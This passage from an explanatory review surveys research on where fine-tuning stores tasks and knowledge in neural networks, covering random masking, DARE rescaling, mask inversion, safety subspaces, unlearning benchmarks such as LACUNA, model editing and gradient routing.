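With two classes, a score of 51.0 is no better than guessing. The best multipliers were about 56 for CoLA and 30 for SST-2. Halving the multiplier halves both the random error and the expected change, and at extreme drop rates the benefit of the smaller error outweighs the loss of expected change. Deng and colleagues also found that choosing changes by importance can beat random dropping when the changes are large and retraining is not an option.

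*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) points to the same role for size. When an entire update was multiplied by 1.5, updates with a relative size below 0.01 tended to keep at least half of their benefit, while larger ones tended to lose more than half. This rule fitted seven of eight cases, but the researchers formulated it after seeing the outcomes.

The subset does not strictly have to be random. In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of dividing the parameter changes in Llama 3 8B into two groups. Each time, they multiplied one group by k, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the other by a factor meant to compensate. The model scored 75% to 76% on GSM8K with a random division, and 74% to 76% when the changes were divided into negative and positive ones.

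The third division used the sign of each change multiplied by its gradient, which indicates whether pushing the weight further would raise or lower the loss. Accuracy fell to 0.2% or less for five of the six values of k and to 26.8% for the other. Even k = 1.1 destroyed the ability. Tang and colleagues explain these results with an approximation that adds up the effects of the individual changes. But to first order, a k above 1 should have improved the model, because it strengthens the changes that should lower the loss. Billions of small, coordinated adjustments probably added up to a step too large for a linear estimate.

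The experiment shows that the number of altered weights is a poor predictor of whether a model will still perform well. A model can lose 90% of its changes and still work if the resulting errors are unrelated to what the weights do, but even slight adjustments can make it fail if the errors are related. In another test, Tang and colleagues reversed the sign of some randomly chosen changes and enlarged the others to compensate. Performance held up when the reversals were few and small, so the model does not depend on the sign of any single change.

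### Training only a random subset

DARE removes changes after training. Researchers can also choose a random subset beforehand and let only those weights change, which gives training a chance to adapt to the restriction. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, did this with three sizes of OPT, an older family of language models. They drew the trainable weights from two kinds of matrix in the attention layers. These are average scores on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 training examples each:

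| | All weights trained | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 62.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, training about 130,000 randomly chosen weights worked nearly as well as training all 13 billion. Earlier researchers had treated random masks as a weak baseline, and Xu and Zhang attribute their better results to the learning rate. Sparse masks needed rates as high as 0.1, which would normally make training diverge. With fewer weights free to move, the loss curves less steeply and the nearest good solution is further away, so large steps are both safe and necessary.

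Training a small subset of weights matches full fine-tuning less closely when there is more data. When trained on all 27,300 examples of a reading comprehension task, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 81.2 with all its weights trainable, 80.1 with 0.1% trainable and 74.5 with 0.01%. Masks that selected whole columns of a matrix did worse than masks that selected scattered weights, and their performance fell faster as they got smaller.

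Random subsets also work in reinforcement learning. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* reports 20 training runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B, each updating a different random 1% of the weights at a learning rate 100 times higher than for full training. Nearly all matched or beat full training on mathematics. Any two masks had a Jaccard index of about 0.005, the value expected by chance. Training only the first or last layer was worse than training a random subset of the same size.

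Performance dropped sharply once the trainable share fell to about 0.01%, and runs with sparse masks collapsed more often during training. The paper's explanation is that each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's behaviour in only a few independent ways, which almost any large enough subset of weights can produce. Its estimate for one task is about 44 independent ways. But the 0.5-billion-parameter model already failed with about 49,000 trainable weights, so this estimate doesn't explain where the limit lies.

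### A few numbers that move every weight

A task may need very few adjustable numbers even if no small set of weights is special. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this by writing the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ_0 + P·z

where z is a short list of d numbers and P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only z. If d is 1, for example, P might be the column (0.3, −1.2, 0.7, …), and training can only decide how far to move all the weights along this one random direction. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

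These are the estimates for two tasks that ask whether sentences or questions mean the same thing. The method behind them also learns how strongly to scale the changes in each layer:

| | MRPC (about 3,700 training examples) | QQP (about 363,000) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% standard is lenient because it applies to the raw score instead of the improvement. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answered "yes" would score well. Even so, a list of 207 numbers takes less than a kilobyte. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on and was generally lower in larger models. They interpret this to mean that a better pretrained model needs a shorter description of each new task.

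Almost every weight changes in these experiments, so counting changed weights would suggest that the task is spread over the whole network. Random masking is the special case in which each adjustable number changes only one weight, and the same sort of task can then appear confined to a tiny part of the network. In both cases, a good pretrained model can learn the task with fairly few adjustable numbers, and almost any choice of them can work.

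### What remains of the claim about location

At a density of 10%, more than one subset of the fine-tuning changes preserves the ability in many language models. Two independent DARE masks of that density have an expected Jaccard index of only 5%, yet both usually preserve it. DARE multiplies the surviving changes, whereas a mask in the strict sense keeps them as they are, so a defender of localisation can still make a narrow claim about which changes suffice at their original size.

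At a density of 0.01%, the learned RoBERTa grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues far outperformed random masks. Rescaling the random masks would hardly help, because the multiplier would be 10,000. So the particular result of a finished training run may well contain a special small subset of parameters.

That subset may not have been special before training. A model can usually learn the task with a quite different set of weights if only those can change. Wang and colleagues also showed this for image classifiers, using random eighths of the weights. A sufficient mask can therefore locate useful changes within one trained model, but it doesn't show that the task had to be learned in those weights.

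### Inverting a learned mask

Removing a subset tests whether the trained model needs it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained small networks from scratch on tasks with several parts, froze the weights, and then learned a mask for each part.

The mask search gives every weight a number l_i and keeps the weight with probability σ(l_i), which starts at 0.9. At each step it draws binary masks from these probabilities, because a fractional mask could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. To get a usable gradient, it treats each drawn 0 or 1 as a smooth function of l_i. A penalty on the sum of the l_i pushes them down, so a weight tends to be kept only if it is needed for the chosen part of the task. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half and sets the rest to zero.

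In one experiment, the network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. Inverting the mask for one sum removes the weights that this sum uses:

| Network | Removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Mask for c + d | 92% | 21% |
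| LSTM | Mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Mask for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Both networks scored 100% before the removal, and guessing would score 1%. In the LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, each mask comes close to passing all three tests: it is enough to compute its own sum, the network can't compute that sum without it, and the network can still compute the other sum. The feedforward network still gets about a fifth of the answers right after the removal of a mask that was sufficient on its own, so some of the ability remains outside the mask.

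The two sums are the same operation, but the networks learned it twice in largely separate weights, so separate locations don't imply different knowledge. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. They conclude that sharing depends more on the position of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations.

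They found the same lack of reuse with handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of the images in a different fixed way, so a new first layer could have undone the shuffle and the later layers could have stayed the same. The researchers let the first layer change for every task, but training still took up unused weights until few were left. When they biased the mask search towards weights that earlier tasks already used, training reused much more of the later layers. This shows that the tasks could share weights, but ordinary training did little to make them share.

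One experiment on ten-class image classifiers compared a mask learned from all ten classes with a mask learned from data that left out one class. Under the second mask, accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only a little on the others. A classifier without its "airplane" weights tended to label airplanes as "bird" or "ship", probably because all three often have a blue background. The mask had removed the weights used only for airplanes and kept the features shared with other classes.

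Mask inversion gives clean results only if the tasks use entirely separate weights, as Csordás and colleagues note, because removing a shared weight harms both tasks. It can also miss a second copy of an ability, because a penalty on mask size favours keeping only one. Removing that one would then do no harm. Finally, these masks set weights to zero instead of undoing the changes made by fine-tuning.

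### Controls and backups

A removal experiment needs a random set of weights for comparison, but weights chosen purely at random may be in different layers from the targeted ones or much smaller. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a stricter control for its 1,000 targeted weights. It sorts the weights of every matrix into ten groups by size and draws as many untargeted weights from each group as there are targeted weights in it. The targeted and random sets then differ only in which weights they contain, apart from small differences in size within a group. For task vectors, it would make sense to also match the size of the changes in the weights.

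Backups also occur in large models. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model in two stages to do household tasks in a text simulation. The model first learned to predict the result of each action, then learned to complete the tasks through reinforcement learning. For each matrix, the researchers took the 500 strongest input directions of the first stage's update and filtered the second stage's update through them.

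Keeping only the part of the second update that used these directions gave a success rate of 83.6% on familiar kinds of task, compared with 87.0% for the full model, so the directions were nearly sufficient. But removing that part did not hurt the model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the second stage had learned alternative pathways. This closely resembles the network from the first section that recognises stripes with either of two weights.

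Removing the same input directions did reduce performance in a comparison model that skipped the prediction stage and went straight to reinforcement learning. Whether a component is necessary can therefore depend on the order of training, even for models that learn to do the same task.

### Separating safe behaviour from general ability

Developers want to find the part of a model responsible for safe behaviour so that they can protect it during later fine-tuning. That part must be specific to safety, because protecting directions that every task uses would also stop the model from learning useful things. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*.

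Researchers found the strongest singular directions of the weight changes from alignment or safety training. They then fine-tuned the models further on mathematics, harmful examples or a mixture, and either kept only the part of the new update along those directions or removed that part. Random directions served as controls.

The strongest directions were influential in general. Keeping the new update's components along them preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping those along random directions, but also more of the harmful behaviour. Removing them from an update trained on mixed data reduced mathematical performance more than removing random directions did, while harmful behaviour fell at about the same rate. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared updates from useful, harmful and safety training, and found that harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

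This is good evidence against one simple way of isolating safety, but it does not rule out every other way. The experiments filtered later updates rather than removing the safety training itself, so they don't directly test what safe behaviour depends on.

The result may also depend on the choice of directions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety-related directions are easier to recover with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. It proves that the recovery error can become arbitrarily small with these features but not with the original activations. The proof assumes that activations consist of such features. If that is only approximately true in real models, some entanglement would remain.

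### Weights that fine-tuning barely moved

Undoing changes cannot reveal the weights, described earlier, that a task depends on but fine-tuning barely moved. Shi and colleagues, who call them load-bearing walls, searched for them in pairs of image tasks, A and B, in three steps:

- From each layer, take the 30% of weights that changed least during fine-tuning on task A.
- Of these, keep the 30% with the highest Fisher information for task A.
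- Of the remaining 9%, keep those in places where task B concentrates its changes, according to a statistical test.

Fisher information measures how sensitive the loss is to a weight:

F_i = (1/N) Σ (∂L_n/∂θ_i)²

where L_n is the loss on example n and N is 1,000 here. A high value means that a small shift in the weight would alter the loss a lot on typical examples. The third step compares task B's average squared change at the selected positions with its average over the whole layer.

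The search left under 2% of the model. The disturbance test described earlier, with 30 times task B's changes, did the most damage at these positions in all five pairs below. The two control sets are equally large, one random and one with low Fisher information:

| Task A | Fine-tuned | Load-bearing weights disturbed | Random weights disturbed | Low-Fisher weights disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
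| Cars | 86.49% | 5.04% | 70.64% | 77.93% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.92% | 28.04% | 90.47% | 93.39% |
| Food101 | 89.56% | 55.29% | 83.16% | 84.01% |
| DTD (textures) | 98.40% | 50.71% | 90.60% | 94.50% |
| Pets | 94.84% | 51.54% | 91.94% | 93.03% |

The selected weights look much more sensitive than the controls, but task B's changes may be larger at some positions than at others, so using the same factor does not guarantee that both sets are disturbed by the same amount. A control matched for the size of the disturbance would show whether the selected weights are in fact more sensitive.

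The small gains from restoring these weights after an ordinary merge (0.7 to 2.3 points) may also have another cause, since resetting any set of positions removes some of task B's changes, which could help task A. Resetting an equally large random set would test this, and it would also help to measure how much performance on task B drops.

Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with directions. They took the 15 strongest input directions of each pretrained matrix, subtracted their components along the 8 strongest directions of the task's update, and removed the remainder from the fine-tuned model, which affected 1.17% of the dimensions. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 99.92% to 1.91%. Removing the same number of random directions from outside the strongest 15 left it at 99.86%.

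The damage shows that the model needs these directions, but not that they are specific to traffic signs. They come from the strongest directions of the pretrained network, so removing them would probably ruin most tasks. The researchers think each task relies on its own set, because the similarity between the directions selected for different tasks is as low as 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two random sets of 15 directions from the 768 in the layer they show would have a similarity of about 0.02, so the tasks seem to share most of what they need there.

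Whether such directions serve one task or all of them may not matter for merging. PACT, the method built on this analysis, removes from each task's update the components along the directions selected for the other tasks. With eight tasks on the larger image model ViT-L/14, this raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 84.9% to 92.8%. On the smaller ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 75.2% with eight tasks but fell from 60.5% to 59.9% with 20.

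## Tests on models where the storage location is known

Nobody knows where an ordinary network stores what it has learned, so researchers have nothing to check a mask against. Two localisation methods may agree on the wrong weights, because both may favour weights that changed a lot or that affect everything the network does. Some researchers have therefore trained knowledge into weights they chose. In their tests, learned masks locate recently added text quite well, but it is less clear that knowing the location helps to remove or change the knowledge.

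### Personal data in chosen weights

LACUNA, built by Boglioni and colleagues, consists of two language models with invented personal data stored in known weights, and a test of whether unlearning methods change those weights. The researchers continued pretraining a 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, without overlap. They excluded the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks from the selection.

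When the model trains on text about someone in group g, the gradient for each weight becomes

masked gradient = m_i^(g) · ∂L/∂θ_i

where m_i^(g) is 1 for that group's weights and 0 for all others. The whole network processes the text, but only the group's own weights learn from it. Ordinary text still updates every weight.

With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be useful. With 5%, both did, though less well than when all weights were free to change. Choosing whole attention heads and neurons at random worked about as well as choosing scattered weights. As in the random-eighth experiment with image classifiers, learning the training data evidently did not require any particular weights.

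For each of four kinds of data (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence), Boglioni and colleagues selected 200 people whose details the model had memorised. An unlearning method had to remove the details of 100 people from three of the groups and preserve those of 100 people from the other three. The target data was therefore stored in 15% of the eligible weights. The details to preserve were always of a different kind from those to remove, because some methods did badly when both were of the same kind. This makes the task easier than many real deletion requests.

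### Whether unlearning changed the right weights

The localisation score compares how unlearning changed weights inside the true mask with how it changed weights outside it. Each weight gets a number based on its change, such as the size of the change. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random weight from inside the mask has a higher number than a random weight from outside, with ties counting as half.

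Suppose three weights inside the mask changed by 5, 3 and 1, and two outside it changed by 4 and 0. The inside weight changed more in four of the six inside-outside pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Perfect separation would give 1, and edits unrelated to the mask would give 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues scored the weights in several ways, including by whether unlearning reversed the original change, and reported the most favourable result for each method.

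They tested three existing methods:

- SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability, and can change any weight.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- AlphaEdit rewrites matrices in a few early and middle layers while trying to leave other facts alone.

They also built OracleGrad, which receives the true mask and can change only the weights in it. It raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep. These are the results for email addresses:

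| Model and method | AUC | Forget set: tokens still correct | Retain set: tokens still correct | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
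| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

SimNPO made the smaller model forget most of the email addresses, but it picked out the right weights barely better than chance. When the researchers also counted the retain groups' weights as correct, its AUC rose slightly, to 0.519, so even its small advantage over chance was not specific to the data to be forgotten. On the larger model, SimNPO also severely damaged general knowledge (see the MMLU column).

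MemFlex matched OracleGrad's forgetting on the larger model with an AUC of exactly 0.500, so testing only the answers could not have distinguished the right location from the wrong one. MemFlex also reduced the model's confidence in the answers it was supposed to keep to almost zero, which such a test would not show because those answers still ranked first.

OracleGrad's AUC is 0.915 rather than 1 because some of the masked weights, which were the only ones allowed to change, stayed the same. If a share f of the masked weights changed and no others did, the AUC based on the size of the change would be f + (1 − f)/2, so at most 83% of them changed. Rounding may have erased some of the smaller updates.

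The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence against AlphaEdit and MemFlex than they seem. Both methods choose whole matrices or modules. Because the researchers scattered the forget mask at random, it covers about 15% of any large block of eligible weights, so no method that chooses whole blocks could score much above 0.5. The scores didn't improve when the researchers looked only within the components that these methods edit, as expected if the methods don't distinguish between individual weights there.

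### How much forgotten data came back

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's personal data and asked them for the forgotten details again. They counted how many of the 100 people's details each model revealed at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, a large share came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and some came back after SimNPO. Leakage was lowest after OracleGrad. The researchers take this as a sign that precise edits erase knowledge, while imprecise ones only hide it.

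The other kinds of data fit that explanation less well. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite an AUC of at most 0.516. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, so some records may be harder to remove wherever the edits are made. The larger model leaked much less in general, perhaps only because this attack was too weak for it.

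Unlike the other methods, OracleGrad uses the known location, but it also has its own training objective and can change only 15% of the eligible weights. That limit might protect the rest of the model whichever weights were chosen. The tests lack a control that runs OracleGrad with a random mask of the same size. If that control did as well, the benefit would come from making few changes rather than from where they were made.

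LACUNA also differs from ordinary models because Boglioni and colleagues forced each group's data into a small set of weights. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. A method that fails on LACUNA might miss scattered single weights but still find memories that are naturally concentrated in one layer of an ordinary model. Ordinary models may also have no comparably small set of weights for a method that succeeds on LACUNA to find.

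These AUC scores also do not apply to task masks. They measure where unlearning changed the weights, which may differ from where a search would locate the knowledge. To score a graft, one would search for the weights that preserve one group's data, then use the value the search assigns to each weight, σ(S), to rank weights inside and outside that group's true mask. Scoring a TALL-mask would take additional training runs, because it requires a separate task vector for each group.

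### Masks that find injected sentences

In an earlier study, *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) scored learned masks against known locations, though the masks selected neurons instead of single weights. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1% or 1% of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence.

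Five methods were then tested on identifying these neurons. The most successful, Hard Concrete, learns a mask over all the neurons at once, searching for the smallest set that still lets the model produce the sentence, much like the mask searches described earlier. With 0.1% of neurons injected and 0.1% selected, it found 46% to 56% of the injected neurons, depending on the model. With 0.5% selected, it found 68% to 94%, compared with the 0.5% that random guessing would have found.

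Those are strong results, but the task may be unusually easy. Training a few neurons on one sentence until the model memorises it probably leaves an obvious trace, and no later training obscures it. Recall was indeed higher when the sentence was confined to fewer neurons. In LACUNA, by contrast, the same weights also learn from ordinary text. A classifier used to detect masked training from the models' weights scored 0.485, barely above the 0.438 expected from guessing.

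The second half of the study used text that the models had memorised naturally, such as famous quotations, web addresses and postal addresses. Here no one knows the true location, so Chang and colleagues switched off the selected neurons and measured how many tokens of the text the model still got right. These are the drops for Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, after they removed 0.5% of its neurons:

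| How the neurons were chosen | Drop on the target text | Drop on other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming (learned mask) | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients (one score per neuron) | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activations (most active neurons) | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Removing the neurons selected by the learned masks made the model forget much more of the target text than removing random neurons did, but the model also forgot parts of other texts. For example, removing the neurons selected for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Removal alone can't show whether the mask included neurons it should have left out or the model uses the same neurons for related texts.

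The methods ranked in the same order in both halves of the study, which is some evidence that artificially injected text is a useful test case. Chang and colleagues think the learned masks did best because they are optimized over many neurons at once. Removing neurons one at a time and adding up the effects worked less well, as expected if the changes are partly redundant.

### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

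If knowledge has a location and a method finds it, changing the weights there should remove the knowledge with less damage to everything else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this with the control that OracleGrad lacks. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 7 billion.

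They began with existing localisation methods, letting unlearning change only the 10% of neurons that each method ranked highest. On both models, all three methods had a worse balance between forgetting and retention than a random 10% of neurons. The methods might have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues then created a model in which they knew the right ones:

- They fine-tuned all the weights on the 90% of questions that the model should remember.
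- They chose a random 10% of neurons and taught the model the remaining questions by changing only those neurons' output weights.
- They made the model unlearn these questions, changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

The table shows a score for the balance between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning. A higher score is better:

| Unlearning method | Llama, true neurons | Llama, other neurons | OLMo, true neurons | OLMo, other neurons |
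|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true neurons did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. No difference was statistically significant on this measure or a second one. Five runs per setting were enough to detect a large advantage, but might have missed a small one.

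Unlearning methods might fail to benefit from targeting the right neurons because they correct only the model's final answer. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each layer's output to match that of a model that had never seen the questions to be forgotten. Changing other neurons reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the neurons that stored the knowledge.

A model can stop giving an answer while still storing it. Suppose a model outputs a phone number when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is above 0.5. The input x1 is 1 whenever a question is about the right person, and x2 is 1 only when the question uses the wording from training. Training the model on the phone number changed w1 to 1 and left w2 at 0. Unlearning can then reset w1 to 0, which removes the phone number, or set w2 to −1, which only cancels it. Both changes bring the sum to 0 on the training question. On a reworded question,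 x2 is 0, so the sum in the cancelled version is 1 and the model outputs the phone number.

Lee and colleagues' main comparison measures how the model answers questions, not how easily further training restores the forgotten answers. It therefore shows that the right location isn't necessary for good forgetting scores, but it can't rule out the benefit that Boglioni and colleagues report for resistance to relearning. Repeating the comparison of true and random neurons under a relearning attack would test the two findings directly.

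*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) provides further evidence that common unlearning methods leave knowledge in place. It identifies "concept vectors", lists of weights that encode particular concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks. But these locations came from an analysis of trained models, so they are less certain than locations fixed by training.

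### Editing a fact away from where tracing finds it

The doubts about localisation as a guide to intervention began with model editing, which tries to replace one stored fact with another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, which works on activations:

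- Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
- Add noise to the words "Space Needle", which reduces the probability to 0.001.
- Run the noisy prompt again, restore the recorded activations in a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back. If restoring one group of layers raised the probability to 0.462, for example, its effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 50%.

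Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one matrix, to insert a false answer at different layers. If a fact is stored where tracing locates it, edits there should work best. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

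That last comparison leaves little variation for tracing to explain. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer the researchers tested except the last, with average scores above 96%, so most of the variation probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. Their further experiments, which used other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, are more convincing. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in these tests, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

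Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They also point out that tracing shows where activations carry the information while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Tracing can therefore be right about how the information travels even if it is a poor guide to where to edit. By the same reasoning, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored at that layer.

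### When the choice of location does help

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found a kind of localisation that did help. They argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to pick out the parts of a model that turn stored information into an answer. Those parts are used for many facts and question formats. An edit there can block the usual answer but leave the information available by another route.

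They instead looked for the layers that add the information. For 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The layers where accuracy rose quickly were probably the ones looking up the sport. Classifiers were impractical for a broader set of facts because the answers do not fall into a few categories. For these facts, they first found the components that write the answer directly, then the layers that supply those components with the relevant information.

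One task was to change the stored sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Another was to replace one sport with golf for everyone who played it. For each choice of location, the researchers trained only the selected components. The alternatives included components selected by causal tracing, random components, every component of the same type as the lookup layers, and the whole model. Most selections contained the same number of weights.

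They then asked the edited models multiple-choice questions, and retrained them on the original answers for half the edited facts to see whether the other half returned. Edits to the lookup layers held up better overall under both tests and did less damage to other abilities. Editing components selected by causal tracing often worked no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes worked worse, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' doubts.

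The comparison with other layers of the same type makes it less likely that the benefit came from training fewer weights or from avoiding the attention heads. But the lookup layers are large and several of them work together, so the result supports a claim about which stage of processing to change, not the claim that a sparse set of individual weights contains a fact.

The type of location also helps explain why the results of Guo and colleagues differ from those of Lee and colleagues. The true and random neurons in Lee and colleagues' study came from the same pool, scattered across all the layers, so neither set was a distinct stage of processing. Guo and colleagues compared components that do different jobs. They also tested whether knowledge returned in another format or after retraining. Hiding knowledge and removing it should give different results on these tests. If this explanation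 is right, it should matter little which of many similar neurons an edit changes, but considerably more whether it changes the lookup or the answer.

The best location may also shift during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes the pitfalls of using a static analysis of the model to choose which parts to update, and reports better and more stable results for an approach it calls "Future Mechanistic" localisation.

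The results of unlearning also depend on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. With each algorithm, models that represented the knowledge to forget more separately from the knowledge to keep had a better balance between forgetting and retention. Training can create this separation, which a better search can't add to a finished model.

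### Training knowledge into a chosen place

Gradient routing, a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, lets developers decide which parts of a network learn from which data. At a chosen layer with activations a, the training code replaces a with

m ∘ a + (1 − m) ∘ stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient, and the mask m depends on the training example. If two units have activations 3 and 5 and the mask is (1, 0), the next layer still receives 3 and 5. But when the network learns from its error, only the weights that feed the first unit at this layer receive an update. Later layers still learn from the example as usual. LACUNA uses the same idea, but masks the gradients of individual weights instead of those of activations.

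Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, with a penalty that discouraged the network from using more numbers than it needed. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

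This is stronger evidence than a mask that is only sufficient, because a fresh decoder could recover hardly any of the missing information. The separation was also not automatic, since a network trained without routing on only half the digits can reconstruct the other half well, which implies that the two sets share many useful features.

In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the training signal for the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activations that pass between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with this coordinate also included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Los", although their training signals had not been routed there. They use the term absorption for this effect, in which a region trained on a narrow set of examples also takes on related material. It probably happens because the region already responds to similar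 examples, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn from them.

Absorption could matter a lot for removing dangerous knowledge, because developers can rarely label every relevant document. Filtering removes only the documents they have labelled, whereas with routing, the unlabelled ones may still train the region that the developers plan to delete. Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories by trying to remove a network's ability to model stories that mention forests or trees. They added neurons to a network with 28 million weights, used routing to concentrate learning from these stories in the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. A little further training on other stories repaired the damage from the deletion.

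When only some of the forest stories had labels, the method worked better than every alternative tested, including filtering out the labelled stories and training from scratch. It was also applied to a model with 700 million weights. These are small models, and forests are a much narrower subject than the biology relevant to weapons, for example.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed the approach further in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), so that text from the unwanted subject updates only the weights set aside for it. They used this version to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. With imperfect labels, it balanced forgetting and retention better than filtering or the earlier form of routing. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after RMU, an ordinary unlearning method.

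A mask found after training can show that some weights are enough for a task, but not that there is no second copy of the knowledge elsewhere. Routing reduces that risk during training by preventing labelled examples from updating the protected weights. But developers must choose the subject before training, and train again if they change their minds. They also still need to delete the region and try to recover the knowledge, because training on unlabelled examples can store it in other weights and later layers may learn from routed ones. Since the developers chose the location, a successful deletion doesn't show where the model would have stored the knowledge without routing.
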